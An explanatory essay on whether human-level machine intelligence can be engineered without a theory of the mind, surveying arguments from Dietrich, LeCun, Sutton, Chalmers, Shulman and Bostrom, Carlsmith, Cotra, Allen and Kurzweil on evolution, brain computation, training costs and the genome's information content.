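# Is the complexity of human-level intelligence underestimated by those who treat it as an engineering problem?

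## What is the disagreement about?

Human-level intelligence in a machine means performing as well as a typical person across the range of mental tasks, however the machine does it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have pursued it since the field began. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) traces the aim from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, to Nils Nilsson's 2006 proposal that AI should produce machines able to do every job humans are paid to do. Some researchers treat this as an engineering problem that more computing power, more data and enough trial and error will solve. Others reply that the mind is far more complex than the engineers suppose, and that people will have to understand it before they can reproduce it.

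Dietrich and his co-authors, mostly philosophers and cognitive scientists, belong to the second camp. They deny that anyone can replicate an "extraordinarily-complex system" without knowing how it works. They concede that a person can light a fire without knowing chemistry, but must know that sticks burn and rocks do not. They think intelligence is different, and that one "cannot just happen to build a human-level intelligence" and then take it apart to find out how people work.

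Yann LeCun had said something close to the opposite in December 2017, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. Rahimi had told a large machine-learning conference that the field's practice resembled alchemy, because nobody could explain why many of its methods worked. LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day, as Synced (2017) reported. He wrote that engineering artefacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and said the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the computer before computer science. He thought this was because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance.

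These two positions are not directly opposed. LeCun was defending a set of methods, and his note makes no claim about human-level intelligence. Rahimi wanted a theory of the machine rather than the theory of the mind that Dietrich and colleagues want. The builders of the first steam engines were not trying to reproduce something in nature, so they had no original to understand. Still, LeCun's list of inventions is useful to anyone who hopes to build a mind without a science of the mind.

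### The two arguments

The engineering argument, put as briefly as possible, goes like this:

1. People have often built working machines before anyone had the theory behind them.
2. Known methods of machine learning improve with more computing power, more data and more trial and error.
3. Nothing about human intelligence puts it beyond the reach of such methods.
4. So people can build human-level intelligence by carrying on in this way, without a prior theory of the mind.

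Against it stands the complexity objection:

1. Human intelligence is extraordinarily complex, and nobody knows how most of it works.
2. Nobody can replicate a system that complex without knowing how it works.
3. The successes that make the goal look close are successes at much smaller things.
4. So the engineering argument underrates both the difficulty of the goal and its distance.

The engineering argument relies on a disputed historical claim, that technology can come before the theory that explains it. Quanta Magazine (2021) supports LeCun's steam engine example, reporting that the laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after a long and confusing period of building and improving engines. Gilbert, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, objects that such engineering still rested on natural science. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks reliable technology normally comes out of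 theory and regards modern AI as the exception.

Both sides agree that minds are complex, but they disagree about how researchers should respond. Dietrich and colleagues call for more understanding. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist on the engineering side, thinks researchers should do without it. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and rely on search and learning, two general methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

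### Three claims inside the objection

People who raise the complexity objection often make three claims at once. The necessity claim is that nobody can build human-level intelligence without first understanding the mind. The distance claim is that the mind's complexity puts the goal far off. The evidence claim is that successful products are only weak evidence that the goal is near.

Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose the necessity claim is true, and psychologists and neuroscientists complete a theory of the mind next year. The goal would then be close, and if engineers had been building each piece of the theory into products as it arrived, the products would be a fair measure of what remains. Suppose instead that trial and error can produce human-level intelligence without a theory, as evolution did, but that the mind is so complex that the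 work will take two hundred years. The distance claim would then be true and the necessity claim false, and a slow series of steadily broader products might measure progress quite accurately. The evidence claim alone would be true if a chess program beat the world champion but revealed nothing about general intelligence, in the same year that another laboratory, with no theory of the mind, was months away from achieving it.

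Published researchers also treat the claims separately. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) accept the evidence claim. They concluded from the victories of Deep Blue at chess and AlphaGo at Go that neither game requires general intelligence after all. But they leave the necessity claim open, and allow that bigger networks with more computing power may be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue for the distance claim with a mathematical proof about how hard it is to learn human behaviour from examples, even with perfect data. Dietrich and colleagues expect software to replace human drivers eventually, but still hold that the field has "seriously and consistently underestimated" the larger goal.

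So an argument against one of the claims may not affect the others. For example, showing that a theory of the mind is unnecessary does not show that human-level intelligence is near.

### Narrow, general, human-level, human-like

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was a narrow system, meaning it could do only the kind of task it was built for. A person who plays chess can also wonder why their opponent has angrily left the room, and years later put the scene in a novel, to use an example from van Rooij and colleagues. General intelligence is this capacity to apply the same mental resources to almost any problem.

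Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with human-level intelligence across domains. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Definitions have since multiplied. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose testing a system on ten mental faculties and placing it along the distribution of scores from adults with at least a secondary education. The standard in OpenAI's charter is outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which concerns the economy as much as minds. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme grades the depth and breadth of a system's abilities separately and,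 as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, has no single threshold.

The definition of human-level intelligence can determine whether an AI system qualifies. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 57% of the way to AGI, with zero for storing new long-term memories. A few months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They required broad and strong competence of the kind that individual people show. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they did not require a machine to be perfect, master every task or follow the human model.

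That last exemption marks the difference between human-level and human-like intelligence. Human-like intelligence means thinking by processes similar to those people use, however good or bad the results. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call the two "logically independent". A machine could match people's abilities by using very different processes, and one that thought just as people do could still be rather unintelligent. Most definitions of AGI concern the level of intelligence. The "Levels of AGI" framework is based on "capabilities rather than processes", as *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes, partly because so little is known about how many AI systems work internally.

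How a machine produces its answers may still matter to someone who cares only about its level of performance. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply to Chen and colleagues that very different processes can yield similar outputs. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody inferred that they could reason flexibly about people. If a machine gets its answers by an unfamiliar process, good results on familiar tests are a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar problems.

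### What there is to understand

"Understanding the mind" can mean several things. The usual way to separate them comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who explains it in *Vision* (1982) with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The most abstract level is what the register computes, and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits our ideas about fair bills: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions define addition uniquely. The middle level is the algorithm, the procedure that gets from prices to total. With Arabic numerals, one can add the rightmost digits, carry, and move left; Roman numerals would require a different and clumsier procedure. The lowest level is the physical material, which in a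 modern register is wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with entirely different hardware.

Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each, so the necessity claim is less definite than it sounds. The designer of a cash register has to know what addition is, but not how children add or how the chemistry of their nerve cells works. Dietrich and colleagues write that nobody knows how human intelligence works at the level of the algorithm or of its implementation in nerves and body. This is true, but it leaves open which of these an engineer would need to understand.

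Training a neural network complicates the picture further, because the builder can do it without even stating what to compute. A builder who has never heard of addition could train one on a million old receipts. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, arranged as layers of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. These numbers start out random, so when the builder feeds in the prices from one receipt, the network produces a wrong total. A procedure called back-propagation then works out which way a small change to each number would shrink the error, and the computer changes them all slightly. After enough receipts, the network may give correct totals for purchases that were not in its training data. Nobody wrote a rule for carrying digits, and it is hard to tell from the numbers what rule, if any, the network now follows. Developers of large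 AI models train them this way on enormous datasets and then refine them for particular tasks. This second stage is called post-training, and improvements increasingly depend on it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Van Rooij and colleagues state the problem formally, with samples of human behaviour in place of the receipts: given examples of what people do in various situations, find an algorithm that does approximately the same. Finding one would not by itself supply a theory. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors who hold that AGI has arrived, says in Johnson's article, "We do not understand why we were successful." It also would not show that brains learn in the same way. Dietrich and colleagues see no convincing evidence that brains use back-propagation, though they cite work suggesting that some models of the brain come close to it.

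### Two meanings of "replicate"

Much of the disagreement depends on what "replicate" means. It can mean copying the mind, so that the machine works as a person does, or matching it, so that the machine performs as well as a person does. Authors shift between the two meanings. Dietrich and colleagues complain that AI researchers confuse human intelligence with general intelligence, but they themselves open with the replication of "human-level (or human-like) intelligence", as if the two terms were interchangeable.

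The necessity claim is hard to deny on the copying reading. To build a register that adds the way a particular child adds, one has to find out how the child does it, since otherwise nobody could check the copy. Dietrich and colleagues say their point becomes obvious once the machine must have human psychology, including motives and feelings. They are also arguing against scientists who hope to learn how people think by building a machine, and only a copy would serve that purpose. Their claim needs much more support on the matching reading. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic without anyone knowing how people do it, and it is an open question how much of the rest of intelligence is like arithmetic in this respect.

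The other two claims also depend on whether the goal is to copy the human mind or to match its performance. A copy has to account for all of the mind's complexity, while a match can leave out whatever makes no difference to performance. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines. A successful product provides very little evidence about whether a machine thinks like a person, but it does show that the machine matches people at something. The disagreement is then about how much of human intelligence that ability represents.

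Few of these authors say that human-level machines are impossible in principle. An older tradition, whose best-known members include the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, does say so, but the complexity objection does not depend on it. Shevlin and colleagues, who in 2019 thought AGI a long way off, saw "no reason that AGI is in principle impossible". In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues grant the engineer that human thought is a form of computation, and that an algorithm that behaves as people do therefore exists. They deny that anyone could find it in practice by training on examples. When Radboud University quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", the "never" refers to training and the resources it would consume.

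## Why do some researchers treat human-level intelligence as an engineering problem?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a theory of the mind. Researchers who hope that engineers can do the same often start with this example because it is the only known case of human-level intelligence arising. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the argument two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can build a machine with human-level intelligence before long.

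Chalmers defends the inference that engineers can produce human-level intelligence because evolution did. Engineers have foresight and evolution doesn't, so in principle they should get there much faster. By "before long" he means within centuries. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also notes that a critic could reply that evolution may have needed a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

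The argument counts against the claim that understanding intelligence is necessary for building it, since natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding. Dietrich and colleagues could answer that evolution took hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals. That is a fair point, but it replaces the claim that understanding is necessary with the claim that it saves time.

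### If intelligence were a fluke

The fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence on Earth cannot settle how likely this was, so luck is hard to rule out. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever gets there. In either case, anyone who asks how likely this was will find that evolution produced their own ancestors.

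How serious this observation selection effect is depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One person learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

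Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms on heads, but only one person in a hundred is on tails, so she should be 100/101 sure of heads. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. Tails then starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, but her room number cancels that advantage, leaving the two equally likely.

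The self-indication assumption almost fully restores the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so a person who began with even odds should end up almost certain that it does. But by the same reasoning, anyone who gives any chance at all to the world containing infinitely many observers like them should be certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom concede that people may object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence.

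People who reject the self-indication assumption have to look at natural history, particularly at traits that did not have to evolve for humans to exist, such as intelligence in animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since independently evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, can also make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolving a crow's nervous system from a worm's required extraordinary luck, it would be strange for several lineages on one planet to have done something similar.

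The timing of evolution also suggests that only a few of the steps leading to human intelligence were very improbable. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks, imagining people who each have an hour to pick five of them by trial and error, when some would normally take far longer than an hour. Among those who succeed, the hard locks all take roughly the same time, and the time left at the end is about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth took about four and a half billion years to produce people and may stay habitable for about another billion, which would be an unusually long time left over if there had been many hard steps. In Hanson's model with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. The model also implies that more than one hard step is unlikely to have occurred in the six million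 years since human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

This weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. In slides on the same subject, Shulman allows for three possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between a crow or chimpanzee and a person, or the common ancestor's nervous system may have arisen by luck and been easy to extend. Luck in the origin of neurons would matter less to engineers, who can study neurons and copy what they do. That would require some understanding of brains, but much less than a theory of the mind.

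Simply repeating what evolution did would take too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the requirements for the most literal version, which is to breed programs on a computer until one of them is intelligent. They put the number of neurons alive at any time, mostly in insects, at around 10²⁵. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run all of these neurons a billion times faster than real time. A very simple model needs 1,000 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated second, so the total is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³, or 10³⁷ operations per second. Allowing for cruder and finer models, they give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could skip much of what evolution produced, such as immune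 systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

The less literal version of the argument is only that a problem blind evolution solved cannot be extremely hard for clever people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument requires separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems. Supporters of the engineering argument look for that evidence in the growth of computing power.

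### How much computing does a brain do?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made some of the best-known forecasts of this kind. According to the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil predicted that computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2020 and that machines with human-level intelligence would follow by about 2030. Such a forecast requires an estimate of the brain's processing power. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and tried to provide one for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

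Neurons send one another electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's main method is to multiply the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to reproduce a spike's effect. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.

The firing rate is easy to overestimate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and some earlier estimates assumed an average near that. But spikes cost energy, and one calculation that Carlsmith cites finds that an average of 1.8 per second would use more than the whole brain normally consumes. He settles on 0.1 to 1, which gives:

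10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

The simplest assumption for the remaining factor is one operation. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent this with one addition. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) allows up to 100 operations in case synapses do something more complicated, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 operations per second to determine whether each neuron fires, which over 10¹¹ neurons again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, but calls it a significant source of uncertainty.

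Other methods give a wider range of estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computing, and scaling up from them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Physics also sets an upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10²² bits a second.

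Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. In 2020, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. If he is right, powerful enough computers probably already existed. He repeatedly warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and Chalmers thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware.

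### Do single neurons do more than the sum allows?

Dettmers thinks these researchers underestimate the brain's complexity. He estimates that the brain performs about 10²¹ operations per second, a million times Carlsmith's central figure and nearly two million times his estimate of the practical speed of the fastest computer of 2013. Much of the difference between his figure and Carlsmith's comes from the dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its signals. If dendrites process signals on the way to the cell body, a neuron is more like a small network than a single adding unit, and one operation per spike is far too few. Dettmers concluded that computers would not match the brain's computing power for the rest of the century.

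He has some support. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues used a deep neural network to model the behaviour of a single neuron, and Carlsmith acknowledges that using such a network for every neuron could also raise the figure for the brain to about 10²¹.

One reply is that simulating a thing can take far more computing than the thing usefully does. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, for example, would take a vast number of operations to reproduce one addition. Carlsmith notes that his own method, applied to a manufactured computer, might overstate that computer's capacity. Some of the most brain-like algorithms written so far do take a lot of computing to run on a large scale, but this is weak evidence about how much they would need after industry invested in making them more efficient.

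The reply shows only that 10²¹ may be far too high. Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal, so nobody can yet say how much of the detail matters. This uncertainty slightly favours the complexity objection, because researchers disagree by a factor of a million about how much computing a brain does, and that is presumably an easier question than what it computes.

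### The cost of training

Engineers must train a neural network before they can run it, and training takes much more computation. By Carlsmith's figures, the image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train what she called transformative AI, meaning a model whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. This standard differs from human-level intelligence, though she used the brain as a guide for her estimate. Her 2020 draft report proposed six "biological anchors", which Epoch AI, a research institute, summarised in 2022. The figures are total operations, assuming 2020 algorithms.

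| Anchor | What sets the cost of training | Median | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
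| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. She considered the largest source of uncertainty to be the "horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse.

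A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, would perform 10²⁴ operations. Google's language model PaLM had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in training by 2022, without reaching human-level intelligence. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher than the brain figure of 10²⁴. One reason Epoch AI gives for choosing a higher estimate is that human-made things are generally less efficient than natural ones.

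To estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and that spending on a single model would rise to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra then estimated the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

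In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges Ajeya Cotra's premises impressively correct but her conclusion twenty years too late. She was close on spending and on the price of computing. Her big error was in algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year, against the roughly 30% she assumed. Over five years, the first rate makes a given amount of computing 243 times as effective, and the second about 4 times. Still, nobody can know that her forecast for the 2050s was twenty years too late until what she predicted has happened.

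Published estimates of the computation used to train AI models have risen quickly. GPT-3, the most advanced model when Cotra was writing, took about 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶. If algorithms did improve 243-fold in between, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor. Using Dettmers's figure for the brain would raise every anchor except evolution by a factor of about a million, and falling prices alone, at Cotra's rate, would take fifty years to make up the difference.

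In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends the method while agreeing with most of the criticisms he has heard of it. Using such rough numbers to set bounds is sensible, but even the evolution anchor is an uncertain upper bound, because it counts the computing done by nervous systems and leaves out the world in which the animals lived. Evolution already had that world, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, while engineers would have to simulate some substitute.

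### Will computing keep getting cheaper?

Forecasts like Kurzweil's and Cotra's extrapolate from past trends in computing, but trends can stop. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, on the forum LessWrong, says that Kurzweil cherry-picked technologies that improve exponentially. One reader added that the fastest military and passenger aircraft both dated from about forty years earlier and were no longer in service.

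Dettmers thinks that computing hardware is now approaching its limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that people who expect AGI neglect "the physical reality of computation". A chip has to move numbers between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic, which takes time and energy however clever the program is. In his view, the graphics processors that today's AI depends on have little room left to improve.

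Two readers who commented on Dettmers's post raised objections that deserve an answer, although neither worked them out in detail. Dirk Bruere pointed to memristors, analogue components that could be orders of magnitude more efficient. Jeff Brower observed that a brain runs on about 40 watts, fits in 1,400 cubic centimetres, and uses signals that travel at metres per second. So physics permits human-level intelligence on very modest hardware. But Brower concluded that people need to understand how the brain organises its memory, which Dietrich and colleagues would welcome.

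If Dettmers is right about graphics processors, engineers can no longer count on cheaper chips and will have to rely on bigger budgets, new kinds of hardware or better algorithms. Better algorithms have lately contributed more than Cotra expected, so the loss of cheaper chips would slow progress but not necessarily stop it. Progress would then depend a good deal on where better algorithms come from.

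### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that lasting progress in AI seldom comes from building in what people know about a task. Over seventy years of AI research, he writes, researchers have repeatedly put their own knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short run and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs by using far more computing power.

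Many computer chess researchers spent years trying to capture how people understand the game, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Some of the researchers were dismayed and said that people did not play by brute force. In Go, which has too many possible moves for the same approach to work, researchers put even more effort into using human knowledge to avoid search. Go programs succeeded twenty years after Deep Blue by combining search with learning, including learning from games against themselves.

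In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, some programs used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did more computation beat them, and deep learning later took the same approach further. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that searched for edges or for simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn what to look for, and use little of the old knowledge beyond convolution, which applies the same detector to every part of an image.

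These cases are good evidence that trial and error with enough computing can beat expert knowledge, but they do not show that expert knowledge is useless. Convolution itself builds in people's knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Sutton would accept this, since he wants researchers to build in general methods for discovering things and leave the discoveries to the machine. But somebody has to think of those methods, and four successes at particular tasks do not show whether the methods we have are enough to build a mind that can take on almost any task.

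Sutton himself has doubts about large language models, which many people regard as his lesson's greatest success. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text that people have written. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects them to reach the limits of the available text and then lose out to systems that learn from their own experience by pursuing goals and seeing what happens, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

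In the same interview he said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a small veneer on top. This fits the evolutionary record reasonably well, since brains took hundreds of millions of years to reach a chimpanzee's level and only about six million more to reach ours. If he is right, a machine could write fluent prose and still lack most of a squirrel's intelligence.

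## Must the mind be understood before it can be built?

A computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right software. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the need for this software would delay human-level AI for a very long time. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass all human abilities and nobody could foresee what came next. Allen and Greaves still supposed that it "might one day occur", as quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments on the subject.

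### Three ways to get the software

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) lays out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in scientific detail, copy brains, or design something equivalent from scratch.
3. Brain science would have to speed up enormously to provide that understanding by 2045, and it shows no sign of doing so.
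4. A scan of a brain is not enough to copy it, because researchers also need to know how the scanned parts behave, and they know little about that.
5. AI research is far from designing an equivalent from scratch, and is not speeding up enough either.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves think brain science is slow because of what they call the complexity brake. The more closely neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, and the more often they have to revise what they thought they knew. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the passage, in which Allen and Greaves also say the brake will eventually stop slowing research, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics. Until then, progress depends on new theories that arrive at unpredictable times. Their examples of past surprises include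 neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself.

The brake may well slow people who are trying to explain the brain, but it is less clear that it slows people who are trying to build an intelligent machine. Chemists find more reactions in a flame the closer they look, but this has not made fires harder to light. Allen and Greaves also give no measure of how fast either field is moving. AI Impacts points out that knowing only that progress is slow and the goal is distant is not enough to predict whether a field will reach it by a particular date.

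Allen and Greaves compare copying a mind to simulating a bird. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them as saying that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. This seems right if the aim is to simulate a bird. Someone who only wants to fly may not need the diagram at all, and Daniel Kokotajlo uses birds to make roughly this point in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replies that a brain scan detailed enough to record how the parts behave over time would think when a computer ran it, even if nobody understood how.

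Allen and Greaves list designing software from scratch as an alternative to understanding the brain, but they also write that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", in an extract in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the blog Al Fin. If the second statement is true, designing from scratch is not really an alternative. They might mean that a designer could ignore neurons but would still need a theory of thinking. Either way, their objections to designing from scratch are all about the speed of AI research in 2011.

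Those reasons now look weaker than the rest. If Scott Alexander is right that algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient every year, AI research has been improving exponentially by at least one measure. This doesn't refute Allen and Greaves, because efficiency measures how much computation a given result takes, not how intelligent the result is. But their argument needed all three routes to be slow, and their case against the third was a judgement about a field that soon changed a great deal.

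### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained a week later that Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay of his and had not addressed the arguments in his 2005 book. They had objected that his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology improves exponentially, was only a generalisation about the past. Kurzweil compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict where one gas particle will go, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thinks the same is true of individual inventors and technology as a whole.

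The comparison doesn't help him much with software. He says that capacity and price-performance (what a given amount of money buys) follow a predictable path. Allen and Greaves could accept both claims and still ask where the programs will come from.

Kurzweil is closer to Allen and Greaves on the brain than the titles of the articles suggest. He wants researchers to learn in detail how each type of neuron works, then how the brain's functional modules connect, and to use the methods they find in AI. He denies wanting to simulate an entire brain from the bottom up without understanding what it does. In the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he adds that much of AI has progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". So he regards brain science as a way to speed up AI, and he expects brain science to advance much faster than Allen and Greaves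 do.

### Is the brain's design as small as the genome?

Kurzweil's main reason for expecting brain science to go quickly is that the design of the brain has to fit into the human genome. The genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits of information, which gives:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or nearly 800 million bytes

Much of the human genome is repetitive, and one sequence, called Alu, appears hundreds of thousands of times. In 2010 Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes. By his estimate, about half of that, or 25 million bytes, concerned the brain, and he equated this with a million lines of code.

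Kurzweil's estimates have varied. Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* gives his figure for the useful information in the whole genome as 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time, while he gives a range of 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. The differences hardly matter, because all of these numbers are tiny compared with what it would take to list the brain's connections. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, so a full list of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections would take up some 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, twenty million times Kurzweil's figure of 25 million.

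The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram. Kurzweil says it specifies processes that begin with some randomness, organise themselves, and repeatedly produce the same kinds of structure. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains around a billion pattern-recognising units of much the same design. Experience adds a great deal of information, but the same is true of an AI system that learns.

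The biologist PZ Myers had attacked the genome argument the year before in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argues that the genome is the data, and that the program is the development of the organism, in which a few hundred billion cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He estimates that Kurzweil's scheme would allow about 12 bytes for RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. A programmer could not learn from those 12 bytes that RHEB helps to control how cells multiply, or that it does so through several other proteins. Biologists had to find that out by interfering with one protein and measuring what happened to the rest.

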